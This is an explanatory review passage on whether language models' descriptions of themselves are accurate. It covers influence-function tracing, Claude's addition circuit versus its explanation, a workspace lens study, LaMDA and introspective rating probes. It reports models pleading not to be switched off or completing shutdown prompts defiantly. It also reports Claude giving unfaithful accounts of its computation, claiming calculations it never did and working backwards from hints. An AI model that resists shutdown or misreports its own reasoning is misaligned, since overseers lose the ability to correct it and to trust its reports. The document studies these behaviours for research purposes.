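The factor on the right is the direction in which training on $z$ would push the weights. The factor on the left measures how much a push in each direction would help the answer. The $H^{-1}$ between them corrects for how sharply the training error curves in each direction. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, which is why much of the paper is about a workable approximation.

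For a model with 52 billion parameters, the passage that most influenced the answer was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind Hal, a spaceship computer that seems lonely. Another top passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Most of the others were science fiction about lifelike machines, often ones that wanted to survive. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. The researchers found no near-copies of the answer, so the larger model seems to have drawn on the theme of these passages rather than copied their sentences.

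This is good historical evidence that a model's talk about itself can draw on stories. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They ran the calculation on pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the answer, considered only the feed-forward weights, and searched only a fraction of the training text. The answer was also a plea to stay switched on, which is very different from a claim about the number of layers.

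Newer work on tracing outputs to training documents gives less clear results. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) train small add-ons that imitate the effect of training a model on different subsets of the text, then work out which individual documents would best account for the differences. They gave the open model OLMo-2-7B the beginning of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and the model completed the sentence defiantly. The training document that the method ranked as the best match for this completion was a legal brief advising contractors on what to do in a US government shutdown.

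The model may really have learned its defiance from the wrong kind of shutdown, or the method may give too much weight to shared words. It is hard to tell which, because in the largest pretraining test the method's predictions correlated at only about 0.17 with the measured effects of changing the training data, and that was the best result of any method tested.

Other researchers no longer try to establish cause at large scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages most similar to an output and calls this a proxy, not a causal account. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever tracing method supports the story they want. The most useful development for blueprints may be the method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient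 Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), which traces style as well as facts. It trains a model slightly towards and slightly away from a piece of its own output, then checks which training texts the change affects most. Applied to an open model's blueprint, this might separate the papers that supplied the ideas from the documents that supplied the style.

The most direct way to test whether training text influences a model is to change the text and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The experiment shows that what people write about AI systems can change how an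 AI system behaves, though it didn't measure how the models describe themselves.

### Why a guess can score better than "I don't know"

Imitation explains why an invented blueprint looks like a paper, but it doesn't fully explain why a model gives a specific number when people also write "I don't know".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They explain that a model can only memorise facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a model trained only on that text to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it is asked for. Most facts about a closed model's internals don't appear in the training text at all.

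Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues compare these tests to exams, and found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of guessing its number of layers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing is worth 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance is worth nothing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

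$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and the one-in-ten guess is worth −8.

Human raters add to the pressure. Companies train assistants partly on their ratings, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

This account fits an invented "64 layers" better than it fits Khadangi's sessions. The benchmarks mostly test subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, so the habit of guessing would have to carry over to questions about the model itself. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. In the sessions, a model could also admit ignorance and still answer. Most did both, drawing an architecture because the user had asked for one. A request for a preferred design has no wrong answer, so the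 helpful reply is the fullest one.

### Ten sessions are not ten witnesses

It is tempting to think that something must be behind a description if it keeps coming back. Suppose a reader takes the 128 slots for a fact about the real GPT-6 Astra, and suppose ten sessions had all given that number. (The paper doesn't report this; what recurred was the outline.) How far the ten answers should move the reader depends on the ratio

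$$\frac{P(\text{ten answers} \mid \text{Astra has 128 slots})}{P(\text{ten answers} \mid \text{Astra does not})}$$

If the answers don't depend on the real design, the ratio's numerator and denominator are equal, so the ratio is 1 after one session and still 1 after ten. It could be higher if, say, the training text included an accurate planning document. Even then, every session runs on the same weights, so the tenth answer would mostly repeat the information in the first.

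Models from different companies can agree without their descriptions being accurate, partly because they were trained on many of the same papers. They also agree on questions that have no factual answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models often gave very similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of its tests with 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of the 750 metaphors collected compared time to a river.

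Schaeffer and colleagues were criticising the earlier paper, and their criticism applies to the blueprints too. Answers can look alike partly because they respond to the same question. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent passed the earlier paper's threshold for being nearly the same. To know whether sixty similar blueprints are surprising, we would need a comparison, such as designs from human engineers given the same three requests. The engineers might well propose memory, checking and extra effort on hard problems too.

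Khadangi is struck by how closely GPT-5.6 Sol's imagined successor resembles the design from GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, and asks whether such motifs spread between models. Astra's design was also a wish, and neither design has been compared with an actual model, so the resemblance doesn't show that Sol correctly predicted a later architecture.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Astra lists its dimensions in rows, one of which gives the number of working slots as 128. Astra says elsewhere in the answer that it can't see its own implementation, but the row has no room for that warning. Anyone who copies the list, even in good faith, passes on the number without it.

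The format makes this worse because people are used to seeing equations, exact dimensions and wiring diagrams in documents by engineers who know the machine. The most elaborate answers are rare, one or two in ten, but people are also most likely to share them. Khadangi expects that a 200-line blueprint could circulate as a screenshot or be cited as a leak, and wants future tests to check whether models keep the label "hypothetical" inside the equations, tables and diagrams. A line reading "proposed, not measured" inside the diagram's frame would at least still appear in a screenshot.

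Blueprints can also end up in the training text of later models. Khadangi lists this as a risk, and the paper prints the designs at length under the names of the models that produced them. A future model trained on the paper could learn to associate 128 slots with GPT-6 Astra and repeat the figure without the caveat. Sessions would then agree more than they do now, even though no one had examined Astra's internals.

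## Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59

Khadangi had no ground truth for the blueprints, but Anthropic's researchers can examine Claude's internals. In March 2025 they published a small example in which they had both a trace of Claude's computation and Claude's own account of it.

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that completed the Dallas sentence, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1," and then added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but it doesn't match the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found.

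### Two paths to one answer

To learn what features respond to, the team ran 10,000 short addition prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity on a grid. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for "the second number ends in 9" appears as evenly spaced stripes.

In the circuit for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. A parallel path handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The researchers compare the middle step to a lookup table. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers.

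The model needs both paths to find the sum. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 all end in 5, and 91, 92 and 93 are all near 92, but only 95 meets both conditions. The answer is the number closest to the estimate that ends in the right digit. This rule gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5 (here it was off by 3). The feature labels are only approximate, so the rule simplifies what happens, but it explains how a rough estimate can lead to an exact answer.

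The circuit doesn't carry a 1, because its estimate of the sum already includes the tens. The school method starts with the ones because the tens digit depends on whether they add up to more than 9.

The model also uses the "6 plus 9" feature in texts that don't look like sums. The feature activates in a table of astronomical measurements where one period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so minute 45 is a good guess for the end. It also activates in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

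### How to build an attribution graph

The circuit comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another as the model produced a particular token. To build one, the researchers replace the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers with the features of their stand-in network. The stand-in doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so for each prompt they add error nodes that supply the difference. They also fix the attention patterns to those of the original model on that prompt.

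With attention fixed, the direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is a simple product:

$$\text{influence}_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the output "95" receives 6 units of input from the last-digit path, 5 from the estimate and 4 from error nodes. The two paths account for 11 of the 15 units. The other 4 also affect the output, but nobody can interpret them.

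A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers delete the parts that contribute little and manually group features with related meanings.

Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph also leaves out why attention heads attended to particular earlier tokens, though it includes the information they brought forward from them. When the team traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, the method missed a crucial interaction that seemed to work by changing where the heads attended.

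### What the graph can settle

As with the Dallas circuit, the researchers tested the graph on the original model by suppressing or swapping groups of features. They chose their labels and groupings before measuring the results. In the *Polymer* citation, suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature changed the year the model predicted. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as the lookup account predicts.

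Some of the agreement between the graph and the model is automatic. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that certain effects before that layer match the graph. It doesn't guarantee that the effect on the model's output will match, so the team gives that effect the most weight.

The *Polymer* result is good evidence that the model looks up last digits, but weaker evidence that it doesn't carry, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. Swapping in a pair that doesn't carry would be a better test. If someone replaced "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2" while the model was adding 36 and 59, the school method would produce 83, and the two-path circuit would produce 93.

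As a check on the model's explanation, the graph is fairly close to ground truth about whether the two paths contributed to the answer. The researchers also built a graph for the conversation in which the model gave its explanation, and found the same features behind the answer 95. But the graph can't rule out another process, even some form of carrying, in the part that remains uninterpreted. The researchers acknowledge that their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

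The figure of satisfying results on about a quarter of prompts describes how often the researchers learned something useful, and is not an accuracy rate. They chose their published examples from those successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, so nobody could check explanations this way during an ordinary chat.

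### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its actual method to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which contained plenty of descriptions of carrying. It learned the addition itself differently, as training adjusted its weights towards whatever produced correct sums. Nothing in this process required the model's explanation to match its circuit.

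The explanation also fails Nisbett and Wilson's test, because anyone who remembers primary school could have written it without seeing the model.

This account of training is plausible, but the graph traces the token "95", not the explanation that came after it. To test directly whether the explanation depends on the method the model used, researchers could change that method while keeping the answer at 95, then check whether the explanation changes too.

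Claude may have described a method instead of saying it couldn't tell because addition is a very familiar topic. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this default. When the researchers activated "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Michael Batkin, whose name it didn't know, was a chess player. A question about addition might suppress the default in the same way, even when the question is really about the model. This is a guess, since the experiment concerned people's names.

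Claude gave the explanation that didn't match its computation after it had already answered. When a model writes its working first, later tokens can depend on what it wrote, so the school method can be the one it really uses. Anthropic gives examples where the written steps matched the computation and others where they did not. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out steps, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead there.

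### Was the model only showing its working?

Someone could defend the model's answer as a justification of the sum rather than a report of the mechanism that produced it. People who ask "How did you get that?", such as teachers, usually want to see that the answer is right, and carrying the 1 is a valid way to show it. A child who is learning to add would get nothing from a reply about features for sums near 92.

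The defence is partly right. The answer is faultless as a justification, and most users would prefer it. But the model also wrote that it "added" and "carried", which are claims about what happened. A person who knew the sum by heart and said the same thing would be making a false statement, though a harmless one. "You can check this by adding the ones first" would have been just as helpful without claiming anything about how the model got the answer.

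The difference doesn't matter to someone checking the sum, but it could mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because carrying works for numbers of any length, while a circuit made of memorised pairs and rough estimates may not. The defence also doesn't apply to the model whose puzzle answer included "62% curiosity", because there is no textbook method for working out one's own curiosity.

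### Finding the activity that can reach words

If the model learned to add without learning to describe how it adds, the activity of its addition circuit may never influence the words of an explanation. To study which activity can influence a model's words, Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns of activation that make a particular word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

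They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. For every layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over tokens and over a thousand texts. In any one text, an activation might promote a word for reasons peculiar to that text. The average mostly removes these cases and keeps the patterns that tend to promote the word wherever they occur.

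Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the table the model uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. Each token also has its own direction in the activations at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations you can make by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

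### Reporting and control

A lens built from effects on output will naturally predict output well, so the researchers needed to show that the J-space matters more for reports than other activations that carry the same concept.

Researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction and changed nothing else, the model named rugby. They then obtained a pattern for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's activations when a user asked it to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside contained only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variance.

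| What the researchers exchanged | How often the new concept reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the pattern inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The researchers had scaled the two parts to the same strength, so strength doesn't explain the difference. When they also prevented the outside part from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its effect on the answer fell to zero. This is strong evidence that these reports depend on a small, identifiable part of the activations.

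Instructions can also change what the J-space contains. The model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. "Orange" ranked first in the lens output at several layers, although the model wrote only the sentence about the painting. Telling the model to ignore a concept mostly kept that concept out of the J-space, but not entirely.

This control does not seem to extend to other activations. In one test, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine it was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for the actual programming language, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. Real Python code did move the probe. The results were similar for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

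The J-space also matters for some reasoning that never appears in the text. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, randomly chosen replacements produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

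### What lies outside

At least 90 percent of the activation variance lies outside the J-space at every layer. Much of the activity there seems to be routine processing, such as tracking the first digit of a page range in a citation. Some of this activity concerns information the model could also report.

In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then reported that the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in the same language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model represented the passage's language in more than one form, and only its reports and inferences depended on the form in the J-space.

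Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. A model needs some record of how many characters a line contains to know where to break it. While the model was just continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared at twenty points in the text and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. So asking about information the model is already using elsewhere can bring it into the J-space.

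The researchers also suppressed the strongest J-space directions altogether. The model could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions like the spider one fell to near zero. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise hold internally.

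The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. They call the tasks that don't need it "automatic", but they define that word partly by whether a task turns out to need the J-space, so calling addition automatic wouldn't explain why the model misdescribes it.

### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

The study takes its idea of a workspace from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain run without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can use it. Anthropic invited comments from a neuroscientist and a neurologist who had helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the finding a landmark. They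 are particularly interested that training produced such a structure without anyone designing it.

They also raised doubts in their draft, so the Anthropic team ran new experiments. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. The team gave the model artificial blends of two country names. In early layers the activations varied smoothly with the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other.

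The estimate of 25 active concepts also seemed high compared with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. Further tests with lists of unrelated words found only about six words present at once, and one or two in any single layer. The lens showed the result of mental arithmetic in 95 percent of trials, but in only 72 percent when the model was also asked to concentrate on a concept. Dehaene and colleagues accept that capacity is limited but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

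Loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs through the layers once. The model may partly make up for this by producing tokens and processing them again. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations, so the researchers doubt that it has a continuous sense of self. These differences matter more to the question of consciousness than to whether the J-space determines what a model can report.

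They also want to know whether the J-space represents confidence, errors and the limits of what the model knows, which matters more for self-descriptions. So far the evidence is slight. When the model failed to keep a forbidden concept out of its J-space, words such as "damn" appeared there, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, caused them.

The commentary grew out of several exchanges with the Anthropic team. Those exchanges improved the experiments but make the commentary less independent than an ordinary review. In the same document, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace.

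### Does the workspace study explain the addition case?

The study tests arithmetic, but none of its experiments asks a model how it added. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 work out 3² − 2 while it copied the sentence about the painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

In a longer problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 133, or 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, or 63 + 7. The model was evidently using these intermediate results. But replacing 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, and the researchers conclude that the first addition took place outside the J-space and only its result entered.

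This fits the earlier case well. If Claude 3.5 Haiku works in a similar way, it could report its answer of 95 but not the estimate or the last-digit lookup. When asked for its method, it could instead give the explanation it had learned from text. Dehaene and colleagues make the same connection, but add that it isn't yet sufficiently documented.

That caution is justified because the two studies used different models and the lens is unreliable for numbers. In a test that swapped number words across several simple questions, none of the 48 attempts at normal strength produced the expected answer, compared with 42 of 48 for countries. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't match.

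An appendix to the study applies the lens to the weights of individual addition features. One feature responds to sums ending in 95. Its input weights favour numbers that end in 5 and numbers close to 95, and its output weights promote 95. The feature looks very much like the place where the model combines a rough estimate with a last digit, and the lens can partly read it. So addition and the J-space may not be cleanly separated.

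The lens also lists single tokens without showing how they relate. It could show "nine" and "seven", but a method such as "estimate the sum, then match the last digit" would be hard to recognise in a list of words, even if the model could report it.

Researchers could test the connection directly by asking a model how it added two numbers and applying the lens while it processes the question and writes its explanation. The line-length experiment suggests that the question might bring a word like "approximately" into the J-space. If "carry" appears instead, they could replace it with another word. If the explanation then changed but the model still added by the same two paths, that would be good evidence that separate processes produce the explanation and the addition.

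## Claims about emotion variables and ratings of inner states

An account of a feeling is harder to check than the sum that Claude was explaining. The best-known such account came from LaMDA, a chatbot that Google built on a language model. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine (2022) asked how he could tell that it really felt the emotions it described. LaMDA answered that anyone who looked into its code would see "variables that can keep track of emotions that I have and don't have". It added, "If I didn't actually feel emotions I would not have those variables."

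Lemoine replied that it was "not quite that easy". He said LaMDA was mostly a neural network and guessed that it had many billions of weights. He said some of them might correspond to feelings, but "we don't know how to find them". Later in the conversation, he told LaMDA that reading its activations would be a way to check whether its answers were accurate.

The word "variables" suits an ordinary program, where a programmer can name a place in memory "mood" and print what it holds. In a language model, only activations could track a changing emotion, because the weights don't change during a conversation. Supporting LaMDA's claim would have required finding a pattern of activations that rose and fell with an emotion, then showing that LaMDA's statement depended on it. Lemoine had neither kind of evidence. Even if such variables existed, they wouldn't show that LaMDA felt emotions, because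 a video game can store a number for a monster's anger without anything being angry.

Other answers in the transcript look borrowed from human writing. LaMDA said that time with friends and family gave it joy and that it meditated every day. The prompts also encouraged this kind of answer. Lemoine opened by assuming that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and later said the purpose of the conversation was to convince engineers that it was a person. He combined several chats and edited some of the prompts, but says he never edited LaMDA's replies.

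Lemoine published the interview on June 11, 2022, according to Last Week in AI's *LaMDA’s Sentience is Nonsense*. The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* reported that Google put him on leave and strongly denied that LaMDA had any capacity for sentience.

### Asking for a number from 0 to 9

Four years later, researchers could look for such patterns in open models. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models to rate their own states and compared the ratings with probes. Their first version focused on a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and was optimistic, with correlations between ratings and probes of 0.40 to 0.76, depending on the state. After extending the study to eight models, they were much less optimistic.

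The eight models come from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each held 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday matters such as repairing a faucet. The researchers wrote the other forty, with titles like "Another rejected application" and "Constant notifications", to bring out a particular state.

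After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and added one question to the copy, asking the model to rate how happy it was right now from 0 to 9 and to write only the number. In other copies, they asked about interest, focus and impulsivity. They never put the ratings back into the original conversation, so the ratings couldn't affect later turns.

Models tend to give the same few digits over and over, so the researchers calculated the rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

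$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i)$$

If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the rating is the weighted average, 5.3, though the most likely digit is 5. For three of the four states, this average followed the probes more closely than the digit a user would see. The study therefore gave the models a better chance of matching the probes than an ordinary chat does.

### Building a probe for happiness

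To build the happiness probe, the researchers gave each model 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, and had it answer each one twice. One set of hidden instructions told it to write in a sad tone and that it was "really, profoundly sad". The other set did the same for happiness. The probe's direction at each layer is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers, with each entry divided by how much it normally varies:

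$$v \propto \frac{\bar h_{\text{happy}} - \bar h_{\text{sad}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{happy}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{sad}}\right)}$$

Without the division, a single entry that varies widely could dominate the direction. This happens in the Gemma models, where the undivided version stopped separating happy from sad at many layers, or reversed them. To score new text, the researchers multiply its activations by $v$ and add up the results. A higher score means the activations look more like those behind the happy answers.

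Eight models and four states make 32 model-concept pairs, each with its own probe. All 32 probes separated short test texts such as "I feel light and excited about today" and "I feel a heavy emptiness that I can't explain." This result slightly overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers used the same texts to choose the layer.

Two further tests are more convincing. In one, the researchers steered each model by adding the probe's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote a reply. Another language model then judged which of two replies sounded, for example, happier or more focused. It chose the reply steered that way in 63 to 97 percent of comparisons, depending on the pair, with a median of 82 percent.

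The other test took place inside the long conversations. The researchers asked for a reply in "the happiest way possible" or its opposite, deleted that request, and measured the probe's score on the reply. The scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 31.

### The question moved the probe

Over ten turns, the models' happiness ratings rose by an average of 0.70 points, while their scores on the happiness probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average.) Ratings and probe scores also drifted in opposite directions for interest and focus. The researchers then removed this drift statistically to see whether a higher probe score still went with a higher rating.

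They read each probe at several points. "Before the question" means the probe's average over the model's last reply, and "after the question" means its value at the token where the model's numerical answer begins. For comparison, they also read the probe in the original conversation, without the rating question, at the token where the next ordinary reply begins.

| Where the researchers read the probe | Pairs with a positive, significant association | Rating variance explained in those pairs | Rating variance explained in all 32 pairs |
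|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 13 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| After the question | 19 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| Next ordinary reply | 4 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Explaining 2.0 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, and 13.6 percent to about 0.37. So a user would learn almost nothing from the rating about the model's state during the conversation. They would learn somewhat more about its state after the question, but the question had changed that state a lot.

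Asking a model about one of its states moved the matching probe by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the next ordinary reply. Questions about something else had nearly the same effect. The happiness probe fell by 2.81 standard deviations when the question was about the model's happiness and by 2.85 when it was about the length of the last response. On average, every type of question moved the models towards the sad, bored, distracted and impulsive ends of the scales.

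This may be due more to the answer format than to being asked. All the questions required a bare number, and the models gave the "bored" answers under instructions to keep replies minimal. A probe built from those answers could be responding to how short the upcoming reply will be. Interest moved the most, by 5.3 standard deviations, which fits this guess. Asking for a paragraph instead of a digit would test it.

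When the researchers reworded the question to ask how the model had felt while writing its last response, the link between its ratings and its earlier state became only slightly stronger. Using a single token did not give the later reading an unfair advantage, because a single token from before the question matched the ratings about as poorly as the average over the whole reply.

The state after the happiness question predicted the happiness rating much better than the state after the length question did, though both questions had moved the probe about equally far. In some pairs, the state after the question was a strong predictor of the rating. For interest in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, a difference of one standard deviation in the probe after the question corresponded to a difference of 0.88 standard deviations in the rating, compared with 0.11 for the probe before the question.

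For the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, the new associations with the state before the question are between 0.01 and 0.06 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe. The first version looked much better, and it is hard to say exactly why. The researchers had changed how they built the probes, the set of conversations and the statistical analysis, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

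Psychologists have a similar problem with people. Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which asking people to report an emotion changed their physical response to it.

### A focus rating that followed the happiness probe

A useful rating of happiness should follow the happiness probe more closely than the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. Across the four states, the probe for the rated state had the strongest association with the rating in only 9 of the 32 pairs, and the weakest in 10. When the researchers shuffled which probe was matched to each rating, the matched probe had the strongest association in about 8 pairs by chance.

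In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, the focus rating was strongly associated with the happiness probe (0.67) and barely with the focus probe (0.03). A developer who saw the focus rating fall and concluded that the model was getting distracted would probably be wrong.

Similarity between the probes explains little of this, because the ratings tend to rise and fall together even for states whose probes don't. Happiness and focus ratings correlated at 0.42, but the matching probes correlated at −0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it. The models may have been rating their general impression of how well the conversation was going, rather than each state separately.

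Some of the ratings seem to be about the conversation as a whole rather than the model. The researchers also asked how happy "the assistant" and the user seemed, and the model's rating of its own happiness was related to both. The model's rating of its own focus followed the rating of the user's focus more closely than the rating of the assistant's.

There is a little evidence that each rating is specific to the state it describes. When the researchers compared the strength of the associations instead of counting how often the matching probe ranked first, ratings were linked to their matching probes slightly more strongly than chance would predict. Bigger models didn't reliably do better. Their ratings of different states were less alike, but no more closely tied to the model's state before the question.

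### Why steering still changed the numbers

The researchers also steered the models while they read the whole conversation and answered the question. Steering towards happiness should raise the happiness rating if the rating depends on that direction. Across the four states, the rating moved significantly the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairs. The average difference between steering one way and the other was 2.1 points for happiness and about 1 point for each of the other states. The rating moved significantly the wrong way in two pairs, including by 4.6 points for impulsivity in the smallest Gemma.

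A number can respond to a state and still be a poor reading of it. Suppose the rating is

$$r = a\,s + u$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ is how much the rating responds to it, and $u$ is everything else that affects the rating. A steering experiment estimates $a$. The share of the rating's variance that comes from the state is $a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)/\mathrm{Var}(r)$, provided $s$ and $u$ are unrelated.

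As a made-up example, suppose $a$ is 0.1, the state has a standard deviation of 1 in normal conversation, and the rating has a standard deviation of 0.7. The state then accounts for 0.01/0.49, or about 2 percent, of the rating's variance. But pushing the state from −10 to +10 raises the rating by 2 points. Steering in the real experiments was about this extreme. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, it moved the probe score on the last reply by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation.

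The rating may also respond to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers steered two models along 20 random directions at the same strength. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, the matching probe moved the rating more than every random direction for interest, focus and impulsivity. For happiness, 7 of the 20 random directions had a bigger effect. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, the probe had a bigger effect than all 20 only for happiness.

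The timing of the steering mattered most. When the researchers steered the 3-billion-parameter model only before the question, the ratings for happiness, interest and impulsivity changed by at most 0.04 points, but the focus rating changed by 0.81. Steering from the question onwards produced between 68 and 104 percent of the full effect. Steering therefore changes a rating mostly by changing the model's state while it answers.

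This is better evidence than the weak correlations, at least for this one model. A noisy probe makes a correlation look weaker than it is, but here the researchers moved the state a long way themselves instead of relying on natural variation. The model could also have picked up the earlier state through its stored keys and values, as the model in *Latent Introspection* did, but three of the four ratings hardly changed.

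By Lindsey's criteria, the ratings are partly grounded in the state after the question but not very accurate. Steering doesn't establish metacognitive representation either, because it could simply make a high digit more likely, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

### What a happiness probe measures

A weak match between a rating and a probe could be due to the probe. The hidden instructions asked for a sad or happy tone, and the judge compared how the replies sounded, so these probes are good measures of emotional style. None of these tests shows that the model has a mood apart from the style of what it is writing.

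Having a model act out an emotion also affects the probe. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares emotion directions across twelve models using passages that describe emotions in the third person. It avoids role-play and first-person writing because earlier work by Jeong found that both can shift the extracted direction. Martorell and Bianchi's probes come from a model acting sad and happy, so probes built from third-person descriptions might give somewhat different results.

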